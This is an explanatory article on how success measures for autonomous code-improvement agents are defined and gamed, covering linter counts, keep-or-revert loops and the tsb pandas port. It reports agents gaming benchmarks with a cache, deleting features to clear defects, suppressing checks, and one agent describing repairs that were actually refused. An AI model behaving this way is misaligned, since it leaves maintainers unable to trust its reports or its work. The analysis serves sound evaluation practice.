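# Success measures for AI agents that continuously improve a codebase

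## What is a code-improvement agent, and why does it need a success measure?

A code-improvement agent is an AI agent that runs repeatedly on a software project and proposes changes without a separate request for each one. An AI agent here is a language model with tools to read the project's files, edit them and run commands. Some of these agents run every night, and others run whenever a certain event occurs in the project. A typical proposal adds a test, corrects a comment, speeds up a function or deletes unused code. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes, usually decides which proposals go in.

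Nobody asks a code-improvement agent for a particular change, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as an improvement. This standard is the success measure, the quantity or judgement used to decide whether an agent's change, or the agent itself, is successful. It is often a number that a computer can easily produce, such as a count of warnings. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from the difference between what that number measures and what the maintainers want.

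### The parts of a software project

A small Python project calculates postage for an online shop. Its main function takes a parcel's weight and destination and returns a price, and the shop runs it for every order. The project's files and the full history of changes to them form its *repository*. A *commit* is one recorded step in that history. For example, a developer might raise the price for parcels over 2 kg and save the change with a short note explaining why. On most teams, developers propose changes in a *pull request* before adding them to the shared version of the code, usually called `main`. Colleagues can then read the changes line by line and comment on them, which is called *review*. Adding the proposed changes to `main` is called *merging*.

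Programs also check the project. Its *test suite* is a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the result with an expected one. For example, a test might require that shipping a 1.5 kg parcel to France costs €12.40. A *linter* scans the source text without running it and reports patterns that its rules discourage, such as loading a module that nothing uses. A *type checker*, which also doesn't run the code, checks that each value is of the kind the receiving function expects. It would report a line that passes the parcel's weight as text instead of a number.

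*Continuous integration*, or CI, runs such checks automatically. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a server that compiles the code and runs all the tests for each commit. Each run is called a *build*, and it fails if the compilation or any test fails. Many projects also run the linter and the type checker in the build. Builds fail routinely, roughly one in four by the figure the paper cites.

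Each of these tools checks code against rules that somebody has already written down. If French postage went up last month and nobody updated the price table or the test, every check passes and the shop charges the wrong amount. GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* similarly explains that CI suits work with an unambiguous right answer but misses problems such as a function whose written description no longer matches its code.

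### Working without a request

The familiar kind of AI coding tool is an assistant, which attempts what a developer asks it to do. Even an agent that works alone for hours can be an assistant in this sense. Microsoft reports that, in the repository of its .NET programming platform, a person with maintainer rights explicitly requested every pull request its coding agent opened. A request identifies the problem to solve and gives the reviewer a standard for judging the result.

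A code-improvement agent works on a standing task instead of individual requests. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* explains that users must give the agent a task each time they start a session manually, but with an automation they define the task once and the agent runs whenever a trigger fires. In one example, an agent looks for failing tests on `main` each night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

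Standing tasks of this sort are already common. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,014 of them from 5,051 repositories. All were written for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system in which developers describe a recurring task in ordinary language. The records cover 4.1 million runs between August 2025 and September 2026. Of the 6,040 workflows with surviving logs, 79% had scheduled runs. But most of this activity is probably not code improvement. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) labelled the instructions in 288 workflow files and found that a third asked the agent to create, edit or repair project files. Many of the others have the agent investigate failures or sort incoming bug reports.

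In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) distinguish three levels of initiative in agents. Reactive agents wait for a prompt, scheduled agents start on a timer or a predefined event, and situation-aware agents would monitor a project continuously and decide for themselves when a contribution is worth a developer's attention. They place GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Anthropic's Claude Code Routines at the scheduled level. They found no deployed coding agent with a documented method for weighing the disruption to developers when it interrupts them. Their audit rests on public material, so some products may do more than their makers have described. If the audit is right, whoever wrote the standing instruction largely decides what is worth doing.

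*Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an instruction, for a code-improvement agent at the financial data company Bloomberg. The agent, also called Pomona, lists possible tasks from sources such as linter and type-checker rules, leftover "TODO" comments, and modules without tests. It sorts the tasks by benefit and ease of review, then prepares a small pull request for the first one. The team that adopts Pomona writes down what "high benefit" means. In the version that the paper evaluates, a high-benefit change catches or prevents real bugs, reduces the maintenance burden, or makes developers' work easier.

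The agent's output was much narrower than that broad definition. Of its 39 pull requests over three months, 26 dealt with violations of a single Python linter's rules, probably because a linter produces a ready-made list of small tasks and nothing comparable exists for "reduces the burden of maintenance". The team merged 32 of the 39. The agent was also somewhat like an assistant, because a team member started each run by hand and team members had added six of the tasks to the task list themselves.

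Many maintainers define "better" in prose. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues found some standard of quality in 74.7% of the files they labelled. One workflow for simplifying code includes instructions that functionality "must remain identical" and that the agent should put readability ahead of cleverness. Tests can partly check that functionality hasn't changed, but judging readability requires reading the code.

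### From bots to always-on agents

Earlier bots used much simpler definitions of "better". A dependency-update bot monitors the outside packages that a project relies on, such as a currency-conversion package that the postage project might use, and opens a pull request when a newer version appears. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) reports that projects went from an average of 48.99 days behind the latest versions to 25.38 days behind, 90 days after adopting Dependabot, GitHub's bot of this kind. For these bots, "better" means "newer" or "without a known security hole", and a program can check either one.

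Program-repair bots took on a harder task with an equally simple test of success, which was whether a failing build now passed. Repairnator, which researchers in France and elsewhere ran from 2017, monitored public projects for failing tests and tried to generate fixes, or patches. Urli and Seinturier (2018), in *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?*, count 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and patches for 15 bugs. Monperrus and colleagues report that all 15 made the build pass but none met the researchers' own standard for success, because each either came after a human fix or was of low quality and made the build pass by coincidence. In a second round, in the first half of 2018, developers merged five patches that had arrived before any human fix. A member of the research team reviewed each patch before proposing it, so the coincidental fixes never reached a maintainer, even though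 they had met the bot's own criterion.

Language models greatly widened the range of changes that a bot could propose. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, named the new practice "Continuous AI" in a project that it dates to June 2025 and marks as completed. It defines the term, by analogy with continuous integration, as any use of automated AI to support collaboration on software. Its examples range from documentation to sorting bug reports, and one of them, "Continuous Code Improvement", covers incremental work on comments, tests and other aspects of code. GitHub Agentic Workflows grew out of the same effort.

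Commercial versions followed in 2026. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, offers *Automations*, "always-on" agents that start on a schedule or in response to events in other tools. *Build agents that run automatically*, by Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma, describes one that checks recently merged code every morning, adds tests where it finds gaps, runs them and opens a pull request. In June, GitHub gave its own agent the same ability to run automatically (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Syme's *Start Your Day With Code That's Better* (2026) describes the aim as waking up to find one's repositories "a little bit better than when you left them".

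Individual developers run such systems too. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes agents that start work five times a day. They first repair a broken `main`, then work on pull requests with failing checks, then on review comments and open issues, and finally scan earlier pull requests for follow-up ideas to turn into new tasks. One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. That is impressive throughput for one reviewer, but the number of merges doesn't show whether the eight projects improved.

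### Goal, proxy, gate and guard metric

The *goal* of maintenance is software that works and stays easy to change. In the postage project, customers should pay the right price, and next year's tariff should take an afternoon to enter rather than a week. No program can compute whether the software meets this goal when a change arrives, partly because ease of change depends on future changes that nobody has thought of yet.

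A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for such a goal. Suppose the linter reports 40 warnings on the postage project and the maintainers tell the agent to reduce that to zero. The agent can remove a warning by deleting an unused import, which improves the code slightly, or by adding a comment that turns off the linter for that line, which lowers the count just as much but doesn't improve the code.

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail check that a change must satisfy before anyone considers it, usually that all tests pass. A gate doesn't rank the changes that pass, so it can't guide improvement, and it catches only the faults that its tests exercise. A *guard metric* is a second quantity that must not get worse while the agent improves the main one. For the linter task, a sensible guard metric would be the number of comments that switch the linter off.

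One instrument can fill several of these roles. The postage project's test suite is a gate if every test has to pass. It is a proxy if the agent's task is to raise the number of passing tests, and it supplies a guard metric if that number must not fall while the agent works on something else. An argument about whether tests are "a good measure" is usually hard to settle until someone says which role they mean.

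Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prometheus*, built these distinctions into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing agents. The agent receives a real repository and a general instruction to improve its engineering, with no list of defects. Two AI models then rate the repository before and after on six dimensions, such as testing, documentation and security, each from 1 to 5. The score for a dimension is the share of the possible rise that the agent achieved:

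(after − before) / (5 − before)

A move from 2 to 4 therefore earns two thirds. A gate also tests the repository's existing behaviour, and a change that fails gets no valid improvement score, so an agent cannot make up for a broken function with good documentation. Across ten models, the mean improvement ranged from 0.06 to 0.58, and the share of changes that broke existing behaviour ranged from 0% to 23%. Both figures are necessary because an average over only the changes that pass the gate overstates the performance of a model that often breaks things.

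As a control, Wu and colleagues applied one fixed template of standard files to ten repositories without looking at their contents, and it scored 0.272 on average. In one repository, the template's only test was `assert True`, which passes whatever the rest of the code does, and the linter still reported 117 errors. The researchers also planted small faults to check whether the behaviour tests would detect them, and the gates for only 24 of the 60 repositories could do so.

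Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997, following Keith Hoskin. A linter count may track the quality of the postage code fairly well while people mostly ignore the count, but it may stop doing so once an agent works every night to lower it.

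### One change and many months

A maintainer reviewing a pull request judges whether that one change is correct and worth having. Many favorable judgments of this kind don't establish whether the agent is valuable, because problems can build up across changes. Suppose the agent sends the postage project one tidy pull request each night, and over six months four of them, weeks apart, each add a small function for rounding prices. Each function is correct and passes review, but when the rounding rule changes, someone has to find and edit all four.

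Some evidence supports this worry. Williams and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues on open-source projects that adopted coding agents, which found that development sped up only temporarily, while complexity and quality problems increased over the longer term, a pattern that can't be seen in a single pull request.

Repetition also makes a badly written instruction more harmful. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues point out that an unclear request to an assistant spoils one answer, while an unclear line in a standing task can affect run after run. They describe a system in the .NET repository in which one agent investigates failing builds every 12 hours and a second attempts repairs. Each day, a third agent examines the output of both, along with the maintainers' reactions, and proposes edits to the instructions. After one rejected attempt to change a specialised cryptography test, the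 third agent proposed a rule that such cases should go to the people responsible for that area. People reviewed the proposal before it was merged, and the rule became part of the guidance for later runs.

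## How are these agents built, and where does the measure act?

Most code-improvement agents repeat the same cycle. A timer or an event starts a run, and the agent reads the project, picks a task, edits a copy of the code and checks the result. It then discards the change or proposes it to the maintainers, and leaves notes for the next run. In pseudocode:

```
on each trigger:                                  # a timer or an event
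    state  = read(code, open pull requests, notes)
    task   = choose(candidates in state)          # 1. task choice
    change = edit a copy of the code
    result = run(tests, linter, benchmark)
    if acceptable(result):                        # 2. acceptance rule
        open or update a pull request
    else:
        discard the change
    save notes on the attempt and its result
    if finished(result):                          # 3. stopping rule
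        switch off the trigger

every few months:
    maintainers decide whether to keep the agent  # 4. later evaluation
```

On the postage project, a timer might start the agent at 2 a.m. Its notes show that last night's attempt to speed up the tariff lookup gained nothing. Tonight's candidates are 12 linter warnings and a missing test for parcels to Norway. The agent chooses the test, writes it and runs the whole test suite. If everything passes, it opens a pull request for a maintainer to read in the morning. Each run usually starts a new session of the language model with no memory of earlier ones, so without notes the agent could try the same failed speed-up every night.

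Only some of these steps need a language model. Editing the code does, but the order of tasks can be a fixed list, and the decision to keep a change can be one line of ordinary code that compares two numbers.

### Four points where a measure acts

The numbered comments in the pseudocode mark the places where somebody's idea of "better" affects what happens. Each can use a different measure.

| Point | What it decides | Possible measure for the postage project |
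|---|---|---|
| Task choice | What the agent works on next | Customer complaints about each part of the code |
| Acceptance rule | Whether the agent's own loop keeps a change | The linter count falls and all tests pass |
| Stopping rule | When the work ends | The linter count reaches zero |
| Later evaluation | Whether the agent was worth running | Hours a developer needs to enter next year's tariff |

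Tasks for Bloomberg's agent Pomona were chosen for their benefit and ease of review, and the later evaluation counted merged pull requests.

A bad measure for choosing tasks wastes the agent's overnight runs on trivial changes, though a maintainer can still reject them. A bad acceptance rule is more serious. The agent can keep trying until something passes, so a flawed rule has many chances to accept a useless change. Without a stopping rule, the agent may keep improving a number long after further gains matter. And if the later evaluation relies on the same number as the acceptance rule, it can't show that the number was a poor choice, because every accepted change improved that number by definition.

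### GitHub Agentic Workflows: restricted actions, improvement defined in prose

GitHub Agentic Workflows mainly restricts what an agent can do, and leaves the definition of improvement to whoever writes the instructions. GitHub (2026) opened the system to public preview in June. Each workflow is a file in Markdown, a simple format for text documents, with settings at the top and instructions below. One for the postage project might look like this:

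```
---
on:
  schedule: daily
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    draft: true
---
Find one postage rule that no test covers and write a test for it.
If every rule already has a test, do nothing.
```

A command compiles the file into an ordinary job for GitHub Actions, the service many projects already use for CI. When the job runs, it starts a coding agent such as Copilot, Claude Code or Codex.

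The agent can read the repository but can't write to it by default. To change anything, it has to request an action that the settings allow. GitHub calls these actions *safe outputs*. The file above allows only a draft pull request, so the agent can't close a bug report or edit `main` directly. It also runs in a sandbox with limited network access. These restrictions partly protect against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions for the agent in text it will read, such as a bug report. Pull requests never merge automatically, and a person has to review and approve each one.

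All of this limits the damage an agent can do, but an agent can comply with every restriction and still submit a pointless test in a tidy draft pull request. The format doesn't require a number, or any definition of success beyond the prose instructions. GitHub's examples of these range from "Improve the software" to checking that an educational program's error messages suit ten-year-olds. The first leaves the definition of improvement to the language model on each run. Unless whoever writes the instructions adds checks, acceptance also depends on the model's own judgement, and the maintainer who reads the pull request is the first to judge the change independently.

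### Autoresearch and the keep-or-revert rule

In a second design, a number determines the decision. This design spread from autoresearch, a small project that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. The project aims to improve the training of a small language model. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*, a person writes the instructions in one file and the agent edits only a second, the training script. A third file, which prepares the data and the evaluation, stays fixed so that results remain comparable.

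The agent thinks of a change, such as a deeper network, and saves it as a commit. It then trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads one score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the commit. Otherwise, it runs `git reset` to restore the previous version and records the attempt as a discard. According to the codebase guide *Autoresearch*, each cycle takes five to seven minutes.

The score is *validation bits per byte*, the average number of binary digits the model would need to encode each byte of text that it did not train on:

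bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p) / (number of bytes)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each successive piece of the text, so better predictions produce a lower score. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* points out that the score doesn't depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, which allows fair comparison between different designs. The time limit prevents the agent from lowering the score simply by training for longer.

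Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements (about 3%). With that many attempts to improve one number, a few apparent improvements could easily be luck. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, and training became 11% faster. This is stronger evidence than the 20 improved scores because the loop had never optimised the larger model. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on a model for company data, and later tried the same approach on Liquid, Shopify's template engine.

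Some critics told Karpathy that this was little more than AutoML, a set of older methods that search automatically for better models. Karpathy replied that those searches were far weaker than a language model, which can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. Kahn notes that AutoML tends to choose its next attempt by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. The difference matters for software maintenance because the possible changes are too varied to list in advance.

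Karpathy claimed that the pattern works for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or for one with a more efficient proxy. This is plausible as a claim about what agents can optimise, but it only requires the metric to be efficient to evaluate and leaves its quality to the person who chooses it. That choice is easy in autoresearch, because predicting unseen text is very close to what a language model is for and can be measured after five minutes of training. A linter count on the postage project also meets Karpathy's condition, since it takes seconds to compute, but it is only loosely related to the project's goal.

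### Autoloop: a goal, some files and a number

Autoloop applies the keep-or-revert rule to ordinary repositories. It runs on GitHub Agentic Workflows, so the restrictions on outputs still apply, and its makers credit autoresearch as the inspiration. GitHub Next's *Autoloop* labels it a research prototype. A user writes a *program*, which has three parts:

- a goal in plain English
- the files that the agent may change
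- a command that prints a number

By default a run starts every six hours. Autoloop takes the program that is most overdue, reads its history, makes one change and runs the command. If the number beats the previous best, Autoloop commits the change to a branch, a separate line of the project's history, and updates a draft pull request. Otherwise it discards the change and logs the attempt. For a number that should fall, it keeps change *k* only if

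m(k) < min(m(0), …, m(k−1))

where m(0) is the starting value. The best value can therefore never get worse, but the rule ignores everything that the command doesn't measure.

The notes are in a Markdown file on a separate branch, where a maintainer can read them, correct them or mark an approach to avoid. According to GitHub Next, a program with a `target-metric` ends when the metric reaches that target, and a program without one runs indefinitely.

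A program can also have a strategy for choosing what to try. One strategy is to keep a varied population of solutions instead of only the best, so that the agent can combine ideas or return to an approach that looked worse at first. In the other, test-driven strategy, the agent picks one behaviour, writes a failing test for it based on a trusted source such as a specification, and then writes just enough code to make the test pass.

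### Three measures in one port of pandas

GitHub Next's main demonstration of Autoloop is tsb, a version of the widely used Python data-table library pandas written in the programming language TypeScript. GitHub Next's *Autoloop is porting pandas to TypeScript* reported that after about a month and 313 iterations, tsb had 55,335 lines of code, 5,866 tests and a complete port of the pandas interface, with little human intervention. Three programs worked on tsb, each with its own numeric measure.

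The main program adds features. Its definition, the GitHub issue *Build tsb*, contains an evaluation command that runs a type check and the test suite. If a change passes both, the command counts the source files that make code available to the rest of the project, excluding index files, and reports the total as `pandas_features_ported`. This is a rough proxy, because one file can hold half a feature or five. Taken literally, the acceptance rule would also discard a fix to an existing feature, since the fix adds no file. The written instructions also require copies of all of pandas' own tests, no linter warnings and a tutorial page for every feature, but the command checks for none of these.

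The list of editable files leaves another gap. The agent may not alter the program's definition, which protects the formula, but it may edit the tests and the type checker's settings, so it could pass a gate by weakening it. Autoresearch avoids this problem by not letting the agent edit the evaluation file. The tsb command also skips a gate if the tool that runs it isn't installed, although refusing the change would be safer.

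The second program tries to make sorting faster. Its number is a ratio of running times:

fitness = (mean time for tsb) / (mean time for pandas)

A value of 2 means that tsb takes twice as long, and a value below 1 means that it is faster. Because this ratio compares two systems on the same task, it is easier to interpret than a time in milliseconds, which depends heavily on the machine. GitHub Next's *Performance Benchmarks* describes a procedure that uses 100,000 data points and, after five untimed warm-up runs, takes the mean of 50 timed runs.

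By iteration 43 the best ratio was 20.663, so tsb was about 21 times slower than pandas. At iteration 47 the agent added a cache. The first time a program sorts a set of data, tsb stores the sorted result, and later requests for the same sort return the stored copy. The benchmark sorts the same data repeatedly, so after the first warm-up run it no longer measures sorting. The GitHub Next pull request records a later best ratio of 0.00000649, which would make tsb roughly 154,000 times faster than pandas.

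A cache helps a program that sorts the same data repeatedly, but not one that sorts its data once. The agent described the cache openly in the pull request. It kept working into June, although the ratio had already fallen far below the stated goal of 1. By then it was trying to return the stored result faster, and it noted in a commit message that the benchmark's fast path never reached the sorting code. A rule to stop at 1 would have ended the work much earlier. In early June the pull request was still a draft, and the maintainers had not merged it.

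The same pull request shows a practical problem with restricted outputs. A second agent, Evergreen, was assigned to repair its failing checks. In more than 20 comments, Evergreen described repairs it had made, but an automatic warning above each description reported that GitHub had refused the push and applied no changes. Apparently the agent wrote its account without learning whether its request had gone through, and the next run started the same repair again. A count of repairs based on Evergreen's comments would have included these refused changes as successes.

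The third program writes speed comparisons between tsb and pandas, and its measure is the number of comparisons that exist. GitHub Next's *Performance Comparison* (2026) shows this count rising from 665 to 666 when the agent added a comparison for reading HTML tables. The count rises whether tsb is faster or slower than pandas. That is reasonable for a program whose job is to measure speed, but the count would not be evidence that tsb had become faster.

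### A factory of workflows

The largest documented deployment belongs to the team that makes GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* describes more than 100 workflows, most of which work on the system's own repository. Some only read and report, others propose changes, and "meta-agents" monitor the other workflows. The team chose to build many specialised agents instead of one general one, and found more useful applications that way. Specialisation also makes it easier to give each agent a measure that fits its job. But someone still has to judge the whole collection, and the team admits that "No one can read all these outputs", except another workflow. GitHub publishes merge figures for many of the workflows, which is one way to evaluate agents without reading all their output.

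A few of the workflows spread one project over many days. The Daily Perf Improver, described in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows*, first looks for bottlenecks, then builds tools to measure them, then optimises the code. The Daily Backlog Burner works through old issues, one per day. Both keep their state between runs. Because the Perf Improver builds the tools that later measure its own work, a maintainer who wants to trust the speed-ups should probably review those tools more carefully than the optimisations.

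### One maintainer and a fleet

Individual maintainers run the same cycle with a much simpler setup. Holloran's agents run on a Mac mini, where a coordinating session on Anthropic's Opus model gives each task to a worker on the smaller Sonnet model. Before opening a pull request, a worker must pass the project's checks and then send its changes to a separate Opus process, which sees them but not the worker's reasoning. The worker revises until the reviewer answers "No issues found". Holloran separates the reviewer from the worker because a model reviewing its own work in the same session mostly agrees with itself.

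The reviewer's answer is therefore an acceptance rule, even though it involves no number. The reviewer can catch problems that tests miss, such as a misleading name. But the worker gets as many rounds as it needs, and some of its revisions may satisfy the reviewer without improving the code. As a partial remedy, each pull request lists the findings the worker skipped and why, and Holloran reads that list first. The agents' account can't approve or merge pull requests.

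Almost all of this behaviour comes from a 544-line Markdown file, which *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) calls the program. Some of the tests check the file's prose. One extracts the exact commands for filtering out strangers' comments and runs them on sample comments, so CI fails if an edit accidentally weakens the filter. The notes are also in Markdown. After five months there were 98, and some corrected earlier notes that had turned out to be wrong, so agents had been starting runs with false lessons.

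Holloran's security is weaker than GitHub's. The agents run with permission checks switched off, and all workers share one user account on the machine. A script blocks changes to sensitive files when the work started from untrusted text. Holloran explains that such controls can stop a misled worker, but not one that an attacker has taken over.

*How I maintain my open source projects with Claude agents* (Déramond, 2026) describes a set-up for about ten repositories, including the web design toolkit Bootstrap. One session, the "conductor", plans the work and never writes code. It sends each task to one of four grades of agent, from a cheap model for simple jobs to an expensive one for design questions. The agents share state through a small database, where each task has a written goal that defines "done". The stopping rule applies to each task separately, and a person can check it without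 knowing the agent's overall record. The agents also follow a protocol of about 460 lines, the file that Déramond edits most.

Déramond designed the system around the reviewer's attention, which none of Autoloop's numbers measure. In an earlier project, Claude had opened about 80 pull requests in eight days, and reviewing them was the slow part. "My attention is the scarce resource, not the tokens and not the code", Déramond writes. The system therefore limits how much can wait for review in each repository and presents decisions one at a time. On Bootstrap, agents analyse every open item and prepare fixes where needed, but post nothing without a maintainer. Déramond published this account four days after the system started, too early to know whether it has improved the repositories.

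## What does it mean when linter warnings and type errors go down?

A drop in linter warnings or type errors means either that the code has improved or that somebody has changed what the tool reports, and you can't tell which from the count alone. This matters for code-improvement agents because linters supply much of their work, including two thirds of the pull requests from Bloomberg's Pomona.

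### What each tool establishes

A linter rule describes a pattern in the source text, and a clean result means that the linter didn't find that pattern. Patterns vary in how much they matter. In 2014, a widely used security library accepted invalid certificates because of a stray line beneath an `if` statement that had no braces. Google's C++ linter checks for those braces and would have caught the bug, according to the 2018 article *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*. An unused import, by contrast, hardly matters because it only wastes a few seconds of a reader's time.

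A type checker establishes something broader, because it looks at how functions are called throughout the project, even in code that no test ever runs. The earlier example of a parcel's weight passed as text looks like this in Python:

```python
def price(weight_kg: float, country: str) -> float: ...

price("1.5", "FR")    # type error: text where a number belongs
```

If the type checker reports nothing, the declared types are consistent with each other, but the prices may still be out of date.

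A count of zero warnings and type errors covers only the enabled rules. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most violated the projects' own rules, for example by having a database module import code from the web pages. Nine free analysis tools, run with standard settings, together found 8 of the 31.

Both counts are still attractive objectives for an agent. They take little compute and normally come out the same each time on the same code. Clearing warnings is also tedious, rule-based work, which *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found developers tend to hand to agents. Each report gives a file and a line, so the agent doesn't have to search for something to do.

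Wynter's experiment suggests that models repair defects much more often when they are told the location and the rule. Three Claude models tried to repair the planted defects. In some runs they had only an instruction to review the change, and in others they had findings from a commercial checker that gave each defect's location and the goal of the repair. With the findings, the share of runs that ended in a working repair rose from 46% to 90% for the mid-sized model and from 45% to 93% for the largest. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the runs with findings also allowed a second attempt, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

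A count is also a weak measure because it gives every warning the same weight. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) ran the analysis tool SonarQube on 132 Java projects and got 95,083 warnings. SonarQube classed 95.4% of them as "code smells" (signs that code may be hard to maintain), 3.0% as bugs and 0.1% as vulnerabilities. An agent could therefore cut that total by 95% without fixing any suspected bugs.

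### Five ways to lower the count without improving the code

The simplest way to lower the count is to add a suppression, a comment or setting that tells a checker to stop reporting a problem. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 Python projects in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*. In the ten projects they studied closely, the number tended to rise over time, and 50.8% of the comments no longer hid any warning. For example, a developer might suppress a complaint about the class name `code_reader`, then later rename the class `CodeReader` but leave the comment in place. Such leftover comments can hide new problems. Of the 1,537 suppressions whose history the researchers traced, 59 hid a total of at least 184 warnings that arose later.

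Type checkers have an equivalent in escape types. `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript tell the checker to accept a value of any kind:

```python
weight: Any = "1.5"
price(weight, "FR")    # no error, same fault
```

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 type-related pull requests by AI agents with 269 by people, all to TypeScript projects. Agents added `any`, which bypasses the type checker, an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more of the other constructs that bypass the checker, such as an exclamation mark that declares a value can't be missing. The averages probably exaggerate the typical difference, since the standardised effect was fairly small (0.32 standard deviations). Agents and people may also have had different kinds of task. Cursor's agent added about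 two and a half `any`s for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added. The study doesn't show how often an agent wrote `any` specifically to silence an error.

When a linter rule contains a number, loosening that threshold can clear warnings without any change to the code. For example, raising the limit on function length from 50 lines to 80 clears the warning on every function that is 51 to 80 lines long.

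An agent can also narrow the check by excluding a folder or switching off a rule in the checker's configuration file. This may be more common than suppressing warnings in the code. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, searched 1,425 Java projects that refer to a particular pair of bug-finding tools. Counting each type of warning separately, they found 8,298 exclusions in configuration files and 2,943 in the code. A guard metric that counts only suppression comments would miss the exclusions in configuration files.

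Finally, the agent can delete the code that causes the warning. This is right for unused code but bad for a feature that somebody has just added. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, worked on the faulty pull requests without the checker's findings in 125 runs. The defect was gone in 80% of the runs, but the model had repaired it in only 45%. In the other 35%, it had removed the new feature, usually by deleting the file. Counting only the violations that disappeared would have ranked this model above the mid-sized one, which repaired slightly more defects.

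Pointing out the defects didn't stop agents from removing features. The mid-sized model removed the feature in 31 runs when it got no findings from the checker, and in 29 when the checker reported its usual findings but ignored deleted files. When the checker also flagged deleted files, the number fell to 2. Agents could still get around this check by keeping the file and deleting the behaviour inside it, as they did in 21 repairs to Python code across all the set-ups Wynter tried.

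An agent can do all of this without intending to cheat. The instruction was to "fix any problems" that the pull request introduced, and deleting the new file literally does that. Other experiments have looked at deliberate gaming.

### When a suppression is right

Banning suppressions would also do harm, because some warnings are wrong. Joos and colleagues describe a Java game server where SonarQube reported that a private field was never used and recommended removing it. But the class relied on Lombok, a code generator, and the generated code used the field. Removing the field would have broken the program, so the correct response was to suppress the warning. A later version of SonarQube fixed the check.

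Other warnings are correct but not worth fixing. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for likely bugs in Java. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the rest pointed to real bugs that were too unimportant to fix, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*.

Suppression can also help a project raise its standards. Suppose the postage project's maintainers want to adopt a new rule that the existing code breaks in 200 places. *Introducing bulk suppressions* (ESLint, 2025) describes a feature of the JavaScript linter ESLint that records the old violations so that the rule can apply strictly to new code. ESLint also reports an error when someone fixes a recorded violation but leaves the record behind, which prevents the useless leftover suppressions that Hu and colleagues found.

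We can't assume that most suppressions are of these good kinds. Liargkovas and colleagues examined samples by hand and found that false warnings accounted for only a minor share, while a significant number of suppressions added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. Hu and colleagues studied different tools, however, and list false warnings among the common reasons for suppression, along with poorly configured linters and misleading messages. So a suppression needs a reason that somebody can check. Microsoft (2025) says of its C++ analyser that developers sometimes need to suppress warnings but should do so in a "clear and auditable way".

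### Counting again under the original rules

Suppose the postage project has grown and its linter now reports 400 warnings, with no suppressions in the code. The maintainers ask an agent to reduce the number. After a month the agent has fixed 120 warnings, suppressed 130 and removed 50 by loosening a rule. The linter now reports 100 warnings, a fall of 75%.

The maintainers then rerun the linter with the original rules and tell it to ignore suppressions. This time it reports 280 warnings, a fall of 30%.

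| | Linter's report | Original rules, suppressions ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings at the start | 400 | 400 |
| Fixed in the code | −120 | −120 |
| Suppressed | −130 | 0 |
| Removed by loosening a rule | −50 | 0 |
| Warnings left | 100 | 280 |
| Fall | 75% | 30% |

The better measure holds the checker constant and lets only the code vary:

fall = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

The starting and final counts are comparable only if both use the same version of the linter, the original rules and the original list of files, and both include suppressed warnings. If the project had already contained 60 suppressed warnings, the correct starting count would be 460 instead of 400.

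This measure still counts warnings that were suppressed for good reason. If a maintainer reads the 130 suppressions and agrees with 50 of them, those 50 were never problems, so it is fair to subtract them from both counts. That leaves 230 warnings out of 350, a fall of 34%. The full breakdown is more informative than any single percentage: 120 fixed, 50 suppressed for good reason, 80 suppressed without one, 50 hidden by a rule change and 100 untouched. Maintainers can also use it to decide what to look at next, probably the 80 unjustified suppressions.

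If an agent fixes 120 warnings and introduces 30 others, the total falls by only 90 and doesn't show which warnings are new. To identify the new ones, a program has to match warnings from before the change with those after it, allowing for lines that have moved.

With ESLint, the second count is easy to get. According to ESLint's *Command Line Interface*, the option `--no-inline-config` stops comments from changing the rules. The maintainers also have to set aside any bulk suppressions and keep a copy of the original configuration where the agent can't edit it, as autoresearch does with its evaluation file.

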